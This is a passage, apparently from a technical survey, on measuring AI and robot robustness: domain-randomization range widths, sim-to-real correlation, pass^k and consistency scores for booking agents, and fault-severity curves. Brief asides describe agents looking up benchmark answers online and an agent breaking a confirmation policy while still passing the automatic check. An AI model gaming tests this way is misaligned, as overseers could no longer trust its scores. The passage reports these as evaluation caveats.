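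Akkaya and colleagues think wide ranges help because they force the controller to adapt. Training fixes the controller's weights, but its memory still carries information from one moment to the next. A single way of moving may work across narrow ranges, but across wide ones the controller does better if it infers what kind of cube it is holding and adjusts.

To test this, the team trained a small separate network to predict from the controller's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Guessing would be right half the time. After 4.8 seconds of handling, the network was right 68% of the time for ADR (Small), 75% for ADR (Medium), 79% for ADR (Large) and 83% for ADR (XL). The controllers with wider ranges had therefore stored more about the block's size, although nobody had trained them to record it. But, as before, the controllers with wider ranges had also trained for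 longer.

The Rubik's cube controller also showed signs of adapting. Over 10,000 simulated attempts, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around four seconds each. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through an attempt, it slowed down again and then recovered. On the physical hand, the controller still managed some moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe, none of which were in its training. The researchers did not count successes under these conditions.

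If this explanation is right, range width could predict performance on disturbances outside the ranges, because the controller has learned to adjust. It also applies only if the agent gets useful feedback early enough to act on it, as the hand does during the first flip.

### Widening ranges while keeping a minimum success rate

The method in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, called DORAEMON, has done better than ADR on a real robot. It treats the widening of ranges as an optimization problem:

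maximize H(ν) subject to P(success) ≥ α

Here ν is the distribution from which training draws its settings, H is its entropy, and α is the lowest acceptable success rate over that whole distribution. The method repeats four steps:

1. Draw settings from the current distribution, run an episode with each, and use the episodes to improve the controller.
2. Estimate how often the controller would succeed under a slightly different distribution, by giving more weight to those past episodes whose settings would become more common.
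3. Move to the distribution with the highest entropy that keeps the estimated success rate at or above α, within a limit on how far the distribution may change at once.
4. If the success rate has fallen below α, first move towards settings where the controller succeeds more often.

DORAEMON can give some values in a range more weight than others, where ADR treats them all equally.

Tiboni and colleagues compared the methods on six simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They scored every controller on the widest ranges they allowed, so that no method could gain from being tested on easier conditions. DORAEMON beat ADR on all six tasks. Raising α, the success rate required during training, from 50% to 90% kept the distribution narrower, and the resulting controllers did worse across the full ranges. This supports the idea that training on more variety helps, even when it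 means failing more often in training. However, performance on two of the tasks got worse late in training, and the researchers suspect that settings too hard for any controller had destabilized learning.

They then trained a robot arm to push a box without giving it the box's centre of mass, and randomized 17 settings during training. A push succeeded if the box ended within 3 centimetres of the target. The table gives each method's success rate over 10,000 attempts in simulation, across the full ranges, and over 30 attempts on the physical arm.

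| Training method | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Widest ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| No randomization | 15.06% | 13.33% |
| ADR | 30.45% | 26.67% |
| LSDR | 37.77% | 46.67% |
| DORAEMON | 66.57% | 60% |

LSDR, an earlier method, fits the training distribution to a set of reference ranges. All ten controllers trained on the widest ranges from the start failed to learn anything useful, even though their training distribution had the highest possible entropy. They are the clearest evidence that more variety is not always better. Tiboni and colleagues attribute ADR's weak result to ranges that grew too slowly to cover enough variety, which is consistent with the view that mastering a wider range leads to better performance on real robots.

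The simulated score in this table, which measured coverage rather than range width, closely predicted the real score. Developers who can measure coverage get a score that means the same thing for every training method, including those without adjustable ranges.

The ranking depends on what counts as success. ADR's pushes left the box an average of 4.17 centimetres from the target, compared with 7.38 for LSDR, but fewer of ADR's pushes left it within 3 centimetres. With a different cutoff, ADR might have come second.

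### A second robot hand

NVIDIA's *DeXtreme* repeated the block-turning task with a cheaper hand that has four fingers instead of five. Its ADR controller averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive successes on three different days, with ten attempts each day. A controller trained on hand-set ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. In simulation they had scored about 38 and 35, so the difference was again much smaller in simulation than on the real robot. The ADR controller also recovered from awkward positions in which the other got stuck. But it trained for 60 hours and the other for 34, so it had the advantage of longer training as well as wider ranges.

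The highest ADR entropy that Handa and colleagues reached was about −0.2 npd. On OpenAI's scale, that would fall between the controller with hand-set ranges, which averaged 2.7 successes, and ADR (Medium), which averaged 3.2. Their NVIDIA controller averaged 23.1 successes with scores capped at 50, as OpenAI's were. The two projects used different hands, simulators and randomized settings, so their entropies are not comparable and the higher score does not contradict OpenAI's result.

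Handa and colleagues found that controllers trained with the same ranges but different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, performed very differently on the real hand. They suspect that training can produce many ways of moving that work equally well in the simulator but differently on the robot. They didn't confirm this with a rigorous experiment because real tests were slow. If they are right, testing one controller at each width is not enough to show the effect of width. OpenAI's ranking has this weakness, since a different seed for ADR (XL) or ADR (XXL) might have changed their order.

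The NVIDIA team suggested studying directly how performance on real robots relates to the amount of randomization, both in total and for each setting. Their tests, like OpenAI's, were designed mainly to produce a good controller.

More recent systems have the same limitation. *LUCID* trained a robot controller in a simulator that grew harder as the controller improved. The robot then succeeded in 73% of attempts at stirring, wiping and putting objects in a bin. The baseline used the same controller with a different source of plans and succeeded in 28%. The difference is therefore evidence about planning, and provides little evidence about whether the harder simulator helped.

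### When randomization did not help

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace without randomizing its physics. The controllers worked on the physical robot straight away. Another team had previously found that the same model of robot needed extra adaptation to make similar movements, even with randomization.

Xie and colleagues traced the difference to two design choices. Their controllers received an estimate of how fast the body was moving, and the motors held each joint loosely instead of forcing it to an exact angle. When the team removed the speed estimate or stiffened the joints, the controllers failed on the robot, even with randomization added. Randomization also made the controllers worse at several things in simulation, as the figures for pacing show.

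| Pacing controller | Extra mass tolerated | Delay tolerated | Sideways push tolerated | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With speed estimate, no randomization | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Without speed estimate, no randomization | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| Without speed estimate, with randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |

Randomization made the controller without a speed estimate much more tolerant of delays but halved its tolerance for extra mass. The robot's actual delay was under 4 milliseconds, which every controller could already handle. On mass and delay alone, the first and last controllers in the table would have almost exactly the same average log width, since 9 × 38 is 342 and 20 × 17 is 340, even though one walked and the other fell over. Measured push tolerance distinguishes them, but pushes were not randomized, so a score based on the training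 ranges would not have included them.

Even in the design that worked, extra randomization lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the robot. Randomizing only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, was more useful because it raised the longest delay the robot could tolerate from 17 to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and in reality. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only the settings that cause trouble.

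This is strong evidence against using the width of training ranges as a general measure of robustness, and weaker evidence against measuring the range of conditions a finished controller can handle. The study used fixed ranges, so its controllers did not have to pass a test before facing harder conditions. The controller trained without randomization had a training width of zero but could still carry 20 kilograms of extra mass in simulation. Testing the frozen controller on wider and wider ranges would have shown that tolerance.

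A tolerance measured in simulation may not hold on the real robot. The simulated pacing robot carried 20 kilograms of extra mass and climbed a 13-degree slope, but the real one managed only 8 kilograms and 4 degrees. The trotting robot carried about as much in both settings, 9 kilograms in simulation and 10 in reality, but the steepest slope it climbed fell from 11 degrees to 4. The gap between simulation and reality depended on both the gait and the type of disturbance.

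### Checking whether a simulated score predicts a real one

Roboticists have a standard statistic for this kind of question. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, which compares the scores of several controllers in simulation with their scores on a robot. If x is a controller's simulated score and y is its real one, the coefficient is

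r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the controllers. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation models on matching routes through a real room and a simulated copy made by scanning it. Success in simulation and success on the robot had a correlation of only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in simulation, while success on the robot varied widely. The models had learned to rely on sliding along walls after a collision, which the simulator allowed, whereas the real robot stopped when it hit something. With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.844.

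The models were the same before and after this change, so a correlation depends on the particular test as well as on what is being tested. Range width also depends on the test, because a controller may pass one boundary test after another by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, and end up with wide ranges that predict little about its performance on a real robot.

The same formula, with ADR entropy in place of the simulated score, gives 0.81 for OpenAI's six block controllers, compared with 0.67 for success in simulation. The result for entropy is below 1, despite a perfect rank correlation, because real success did not rise linearly with entropy. It hardly changed between −0.881 and −0.135 npd and then climbed steeply. With only six controllers, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from about 0 to 0.98, and it assumes the controllers are independent, although three came from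 one training run.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) describes another weakness of Pearson correlation. When all the controllers perform about equally well on the robot, small random differences in their real scores can change the coefficient drastically. Most developers also don't need a linear relationship between simulated and real scores, since they mainly want to know which controller is better. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends rank-based measures for choosing between models.

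One such measure, mean maximum rank violation, accounts for the size of the real performance gap behind each ranking error. *SimFoundry* (2026) compares each controller with every other controller that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. The controller's violation is the largest gap in real performance among those pairs, and the score is the average violation over all controllers, so zero is best. Entropy scores zero on OpenAI's block test. Simulated success wrongly ranks the controller with hand-set ranges above ADR (Medium), which averaged 0.5 more real successes, and ADR (Large), which averaged 10.6 more. The violations are 10.6 each for the hand-set controller and ADR (Large), 0.5 for ADR (Medium) and zero for the rest, for an average of 3.6 successes out of a possible 50.

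Simulated and real success can correlate strongly when the simulator is good. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four kinds of robot controller over several levels of difficulty, and *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) uses the correlation coefficient to check simulated copies of individual objects. Range width would have to compete with direct tests this good, and its advantage over direct tests in OpenAI's data depends on a single controller.

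A fairer trial would train several controllers at each of several range widths, with different seeds and the same training time, and run them all on one robot. That would take a lot of robot time. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours to test nine models 45 times each, and Handa and colleagues had to rest their robot hand for a few hours after every 10 to 15 attempts because its cables could burn. The same experiment would be much easier to run on booking agents, which can be tested in parallel on simulated tools that do not wear out.

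## Measuring consistency with repeated trials

A booking agent that finds the right flight today may get the same request wrong tomorrow. Running each task once doesn't show whether a success was typical or lucky, so some benchmarks run every task several times. The usual score is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance of succeeding in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to work every time.

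### All k attempts or at least one

An older measure with a similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks that come with automatic tests, because a developer can generate ten programs and keep one that passes. A booking agent usually gets only one chance with each customer, and a second attempt won't undo a ticket already bought for the wrong day.

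If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then for that task

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate p of 75% and k = 4 trials, pass^4 is 0.316 and pass@4 is 0.996. As k increases, pass^k falls and pass@k rises. When k is 1, both equal p.

Nobody knows p exactly, so a tester runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as

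pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.214. With only two failures, every group of four contains a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

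Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives 0.316, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. If the agent's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^4 is 0.316. Over many batches of eight runs, however, the method averages 0.393, because lucky batches raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. The estimate based on groups of runs averages the true value, 0.316.

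The estimate for any single task is still rough. With eight runs, pass^4 is 0.071 for five successes, 0.214 for six, 0.5 for seven and 1 for eight. Averaging over many tasks smooths out these jumps. The method needs at least k runs of each task, and with exactly k runs every task scores either 0 or 1.

### Agents with the same average

Agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. All three agents in this table succeed in 75% of attempts overall.

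| Success rates across tasks | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.996 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 0.531 | 0.502 | 0.969 |
| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. For a given average success rate, it is lowest when the rate is the same on every task.

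A pass^8 of 0.100 means that an agent has a 10% chance, averaged over tasks, of succeeding in all eight trials of the same task. It is easy to misread as the chance that the agent will serve its next eight customers without a failure. If those customers bring different tasks, picked at random from the same mix, that chance is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%, for all three agents. If reliability means average success in use, the three are also equally reliable when the test tasks match the real ones.

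They differ in how predictable their failures are. The third agent always fails on the same tasks, so a developer can find those tasks and fix the failures or pass the tasks to a person, while the first agent might fail on any request. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy. pass^k also matters directly to anyone who sends the same request repeatedly, such as a firm that books the same trip every week.

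### τ-bench and its successors

In each τ-bench conversation, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's database, along with a written policy on matters such as which tickets it may change. The original version had 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct. Software compares the actual state with the correct one and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

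The customer's instructions and the starting database stay the same when a task is repeated, but the language models' replies vary. A vague instruction could therefore make a good agent look inconsistent. For example, if the instructions don't mention a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time. To find such problems, the team ran every shopping task more than 40 times with one model and inspected the tasks it rarely or never completed.

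Even a careful automatic check can miss some failures. If an agent returns the right item without first asking the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy, but the database looks the same as if it had asked. The agent could do this in every trial and still get a perfect pass^k.

In 2024, the best model in the tests, GPT-4o, succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shopping tasks, and its pass^8 was slightly under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o evidently completed many tasks almost every time and failed mostly on the others.

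The successor, τ²-bench, adds tasks in which the agent provides technical support to telecom customers. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the customer can also use tools in these tasks, whereas only the agent could in the older ones. This adds another source of variation between runs, because success depends partly on what the customer does.

Average success remains a common way to report results. On OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard for airline tasks, GPT-5.1 ranked first on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%. An agent with that average could have a pass^4 anywhere from 0.41 to 0.80, depending on how its failures were spread across tasks. The ranking is also a poor guide to which model is most capable, because OpenRouter directs requests to models run by different hosting companies and uses the test mainly to compare those hosts. The plan for the 2026 competition on CAR-bench, a newer benchmark,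 included pass^3 as part of the ranking in one track.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The second was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after another team found errors in the other 24. Such errors distort repeated trials because an agent that does the right thing will fail every time if the answer key is wrong.

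The protocol calls for five runs of each task under unchanged conditions. Separate tests reword the instructions, change data formats or inject faults. From the unchanged runs, the researchers calculate outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs have the same result, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

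An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for outcome consistency on that task, just like an agent that always succeeds. The researchers chose this to measure repeatability separately from ability, but it means that outcome consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. The two are not fully independent, because an agent with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.81, however its failures are spread.

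Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, describes a correction to this score. The original formula gave zero to every task whose runs had mixed results, so a task that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that split three to two. Outcome consistency scores from the first version of the study are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

The corrected score still overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its runs will sometimes all agree by chance. Its score would average 0.20 with five runs per task and 0.33 with three. The researchers chose a formula that describes the observed runs, not the agent's underlying consistency, which is reasonable as long as nobody compares scores based on different numbers of runs.

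Accuracy and outcome consistency together also reveal pass^2. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the two published figures are enough to calculate

pass^2 = a − (n / (n − 1)) × (1 − S) / 4

where a is accuracy, S is outcome consistency and n is the number of runs per task. The result is the same as applying the estimator to each task and averaging.

The tracker's airline figures fit three runs per task, although the protocol calls for five. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times each). Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The table combines Princeton's results for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2, Claude 3 Haiku and Google's models. Its last two columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming three runs per task.

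| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 of 26 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 of 26 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 of 26 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 of 26 | 12% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, has nearly the same outcome consistency as GPT-5.2 because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks on every run. The top three models are too close to rank, since different results on one or two tasks would change their order.

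GPT-5.5 was 19 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.2, but the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from six to five. Rabanser and colleagues conclude from patterns like this that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. That is true of outcome consistency, but pass^2, the chance that an agent completes the same task twice, such as a customer's booking, rose by 20 points because GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on about six more tasks.

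GPT-5.5 is much less consistent on GAIA than on the airline tasks, with overall consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 in Princeton's results. The overall score averages the agent's consistency in outcomes, in the steps it takes, and in the time and money it uses. An agent can approach GAIA tasks in more ways, and web pages may differ between runs.

Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but carry them out in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in the mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. A different order does no harm if the result is right, though it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Costs also vary considerably between runs, especially on GAIA.

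Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more. Some of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing repeatedly, as Claude 3 Haiku's does. The researchers cite repeated failure to explain why some models became more consistent on harder GAIA questions.

These results may overstate consistency in ordinary use, because the researchers turned off random sampling for the models that allowed it. For the final version, they also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies online. An agent that looks up the answer each time would appear both accurate and consistent. The tracker includes no models newer than May 2026, so its scores don't describe the latest ones.

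### How many runs a reliability claim needs

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives exact values.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
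|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five successes in five runs give a perfect score for outcome consistency and pass^5, but an agent that fails 45% of the time would get the same result in about one batch out of twenty. Claiming 99% success on a task with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the same claim takes about 470 runs. The developer also has to fix the number of runs in advance, because repeating batches will eventually produce one without failures.

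Claims about pass^k need more runs as k increases. For pass^8 to be at least 90% on a task, the agent must succeed in at least 98.7% of single attempts. Supporting a claim that it does takes 228 runs without a failure.

Success on repeated trials of the same tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will do on new ones. If an agent completed all 26 airline tasks five times each, a developer could infer from the 130 successes that its average failure rate on those tasks is below about 2.3%. But to estimate how many other airline tasks the agent can't do, the developer would have a sample of only 26. Even if those tasks were a random sample, the agent might fail on as many as 11% of similar tasks. The developer would need to test more tasks, rather than repeat the same ones, to lower that figure.

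Repeated trials get expensive when a study covers many models and conditions. The first version of the Princeton study took 500 full benchmark runs, according to the researchers' summary, AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, even though it ran each task only five times per condition. Five runs are enough to compare average consistency between models, but far too few to show that any model is highly reliable on a particular task.

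### Repeats under tool faults

pass^k describes only the conditions in which the repeats took place. τ-bench's tools always work, and the same call on the same database always produces the same reply. An agent could therefore score 100% for pass^8 on τ-bench and still fail every time a search timed out. To learn how consistent an agent is when tools fail, the tester has to inject faults during the repeats, as Gupta does in *ReliabilityBench*.

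If all its bookings are equally difficult, the booking agent from the earlier table has a pass^4 of 81% when no calls time out, 66% at a 10% timeout rate, 41% at 20% and 13% at 30%. A developer who tested it only without timeouts would report 81%.

On the overloaded website, where all four timeout rates occur, pass^4 also depends on how the tester assigns the rates to the attempts. If each attempt's rate is drawn at random from the site's mix, pass^4 is 0.79 to the fourth power, or 39%. If all four attempts share one rate, as they might when a customer tries four times in the same busy hour, it is 46%. The average success rate is 79% in both cases, so anyone reporting pass^k under faults has to state whether the fault severity changes between attempts.

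## Plotting success against fault severity

Repeated trials at one timeout rate measure one value of the success function s(λ). A severity curve needs several.

### Measuring a curve

To draw a curve for the booking agent, a tester could take these steps:

1. Choose one fault, such as timeouts, and fix everything about it except its severity.
2. Fix the severity levels in advance, including zero and at least one level where the agent clearly struggles.
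3. Run the same tasks at every level, several times each.
4. Plot the success rate at each level with an error bar.
5. Fit a smooth falling curve to the points.

The level with no faults needs as many runs as the others, because agents' results vary even when every tool works, as they did in Kraishan's clean runs. Some runs at higher levels will have no faults, as happened in 12% of the cases Iannillo and colleagues ran with faults switched on. The tester should alternate between levels instead of finishing one before starting the next, in case the model's servers are busier on some days.

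If the agent succeeds in a share s of n independent runs, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). With 200 runs and 80% success this is 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% error bar extends about 5.5 points either way. But 200 runs made up of 20 tasks run ten times each are not independent, since an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. To account for this, the tester can bootstrap by drawing 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and refitting the curve, perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the fitted values is the confidence interval. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, recommend making estimates of this kind before comparing fitted curves from different conditions, because a good fit doesn't show how far the fitted values could have varied by chance.

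### Reading the curve

A common choice for the falling curve is

s(λ) = (1 − ℓ) / (1 + e^(β(λ − α)))

where α sets the position of the drop, β its steepness, and ℓ the share of failures that would remain even under the easiest conditions. With α = 0.345, β = 10 and ℓ = 0.02, the formula gives 95.0%, 90.2%, 79.4% and 59.8% at timeout rates of 0, 10%, 20% and 30%. These are all within a percentage point of the booking agent's rates in the earlier table (95%, 90%, 80% and 60%). The close fit is weak evidence for the formula, though, because it has three adjustable numbers and only four points to match.

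The height at zero severity, 95%, is the agent's ordinary success rate. The measured point is a better source for this rate than ℓ, because this curve has already begun to fall at zero. The fitted ℓ is 2%, but the agent fails 5% of its bookings when there are no timeouts.

The slope measures how quickly the agent's success rate falls as fault severity rises. Each additional percentage point of timeouts lowers the booking agent's success rate by about 0.3 points when the timeout rate is near zero, and by about 1.5 points when it is around 20%.

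The threshold crossing is the severity at which success falls to the threshold t. For t = 80%, the fitted curve crosses at a timeout rate of 19.6%.

The area under the curve summarizes the agent's success over the whole tested range. Joining the four measured points with straight lines gives an area of 0.2475 between timeout rates of 0 and 30%. Dividing by the width of that range, 0.3, gives an average success rate of 82.5%. This would be the agent's reliability if all timeout rates up to 30% were equally common. On the steady and overloaded websites, where they are not equally common, its reliability is 92.1% and 79% respectively.

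### Range width as one point on the curve

Experimental psychologists have long used curves like this to study perception. They might show someone flashes of light at different brightnesses and plot how often the person sees them. The result is a psychometric function, which relates a person's performance to a physical quantity. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, describe how to fit one and check the fit. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the general form as

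ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − ℓ) · F(x; α, β)

where x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate, γ, is how often a person would be right by luck, such as half the time when choosing between two answers. The lapse rate, ℓ, covers errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a moment of inattention. The threshold is the stimulus level at which performance reaches a chosen target.

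A severity curve is a reversed psychometric function, because success falls as λ rises. The guess rate is usually close to zero, since an agent is unlikely to complete a booking by accident, but it can be higher in a small test environment. If the database holds only two flights and a fault hides the prices, an agent that picks at random will choose the cheaper flight half the time. Its curve would then level off near 50%, which could be mistaken for tolerance of the fault.

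The psychologist's threshold is also the edge of the mastered range. If there is only one fault and success falls steadily as it gets worse, the agent passes the boundary test at every severity up to the crossing and at none beyond it. Ignoring ADR's step size and chance results,

width of the mastered range = λ_t, where s(λ_t) = t

The booking agent's fitted curve falls to 90% success at a timeout rate of 10.3%, 80% at 19.6% and 60% at 29.9%. Moving the boundary in steps of ten percentage points gave mastered ranges of 10%, 20% and 30% for the same thresholds. Width therefore gives one point on the severity curve, and very different curves can pass through that point. All three agents in the table are invented.

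| Agent | Success with no timeouts | At 10% | At 20% | At 30% | Mastered range (t = 80%) | Average success from 0 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0 to 20% | 82.5% |
| Flat curve | 82% | 81% | 80% | 79% | 0 to 20% | 80.5% |
| Steep curve | 99% | 98% | 80% | 10% | 0 to 20% | 77.5% |

The crossing is also hard to locate on a flat curve. An error of 5.5 points in the booking agent's measured success at 20% would move its crossing by about 3.7 points of timeout rate, because the slope there is 1.5. The flat curve has a slope of 0.1, so the same error would move that agent's crossing by 55 points. Fitting several levels together reduces the problem, but an agent whose success declines very slowly can still get almost any width by chance.

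Width also depends on failures that have nothing to do with faults. Suppose the booking agent's lapse rate rises from 2% to 10%, perhaps because it often omits payment details, while α and β stay the same. Its 80% crossing falls from 19.6% to 13.7%, even though it handles timeouts as well as before. With a lapse rate above 20%, it would never reach the threshold and would have no mastered range.

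Lapses matter more for agents than for most participants in laboratory experiments. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, which measured how well people see faint light, limited the lapse rate to 1% when fitting its curves. On many benchmarks, current agents fail far more than 1% of fault-free tasks.

Psychologists also use a staircase, an equivalent of ADR's moving boundary that makes the test harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. *Psychophysics with children* simulated lapses of attention and found that thresholds from a fitted curve were less biased than the usual staircase averages. ADR averages many runs before it moves a boundary, so it may be less vulnerable to lapses than a staircase that reacts to a few answers. Even so, a tester with a frozen agent and several hundred runs would probably learn more by spreading the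 runs over fixed levels than by doing most of them near one boundary.

When ADR randomizes several faults, the edge of one fault's range can differ from the point where the success curve for that fault alone crosses the threshold. When ADR tests the timeout boundary, it also draws delays and truncated replies from their own ranges. These usually lower the success rate, so the timeout range stops growing before it reaches the crossing point on the timeout-only curve.

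### How retries change the shape

A simple model shows why some curves fall gradually and others suddenly. Suppose a booking takes n tool calls, each attempt at a call times out with probability λ, and the agent may retry each call r times. A call fails for good only if all r + 1 attempts time out. If timeouts are independent and the agent fails 5% of its bookings for other reasons, then

s(λ) = 0.95 × (1 − λ^(r+1))^n

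The table shows the result for a booking with five calls.

| Retries per call | No timeouts | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 56% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| One | 95% | 90% | 77% | 59% | 23% |
| Three | 95% | 95% | 94% | 91% | 69% |

Without retries, success starts to drop as soon as calls begin timing out. With three retries, the curve stays almost flat up to a 30% timeout rate, then falls quickly to 47% at a 60% timeout rate. The booking agent in the earlier table behaves much like the agent with one retry. Success falls sooner on longer tasks because more calls can fail. With one retry and a 20% timeout rate, a task of 20 calls would succeed only 42% of the time.

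The model doesn't apply to faults that retrying cannot fix, where the agent may need another tool or the task may have become impossible. *Bench2Robust* (2026) criticizes random fault injection for not specifying which kind of fault the agent faces, so an agent can respond sensibly and still get a low score because the fault persists. The framework separates cases where retrying can work, where the agent has to switch tools, and where the task can't be finished. A severity curve is easier to interpret with the same information. If 15% of tasks are impossible at the highest level, even a perfect agent will score only 85% there, unless the tester counts a clear report of the problem as success.

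### ReliabilityBench

In ReliabilityBench, Gupta extends the severity curve to a surface, R(k, ε, λ). R is the average pass^k over a set of tasks, where ε is how heavily the instructions are reworded and λ is the fault level. When k is 1 and ε is 0, the surface reduces to an ordinary severity curve.

The fault injector sits between the agent and its tools. Before each call it draws a random number to decide whether a fault occurs and which one. Depending on the fault, it either returns an error message without running the tool or runs the tool and alters the reply. At λ = 0.2, 17.5% of calls have a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or temporary rate limits, and the rest are truncated replies, changed data formats and out-of-date data.

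Gupta tested two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the agent reviews its failures. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, average success fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, where the rewording included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections. Gupta also reports that raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered success by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion, and suggests that self-reflection may worsen the effect of faults.

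The fault results are hard to reconcile with others in the same work. The drops reported for faults, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, are exactly the same as the drops under rewording, where ReAct's success fell from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion's from 96.3% to 86.3%. In a separate test with the same mix of faults at λ = 0.2, the agents passed 96.25% of runs, almost as many as the 96.9% they averaged on the original instructions. The published fault drops may be mislabeled rewording drops, in which case these faults had hardly any effect.

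Gupta also misstates the units of the slopes, giving them as −0.38 and −0.50 per 0.1 of λ when they are per whole unit of λ. At the printed rate, ReAct would have lost 76 points at λ = 0.2 instead of 7.5.

The experiments were small, with 20 tasks and two runs per condition, and both models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, date from 2024. Gupta found that rate limits did the most damage of any single fault, causing five failures in 80 runs (a 93.75% pass rate), compared with one failure in 80 for timeouts (98.75%).

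Gupta defines four fault levels but tested only λ = 0 and λ = 0.2. Two points can show that success fell, but not whether it fell gradually. Gupta's framework includes a "critical threshold", the combination of settings at which R drops below an acceptable level. This extends the threshold crossing to three settings, and finding it would require testing more levels. Finding an 80% threshold would also require harsher conditions, because reported success was still 84% with rewording and faults combined.

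### Princeton's fault-robustness score

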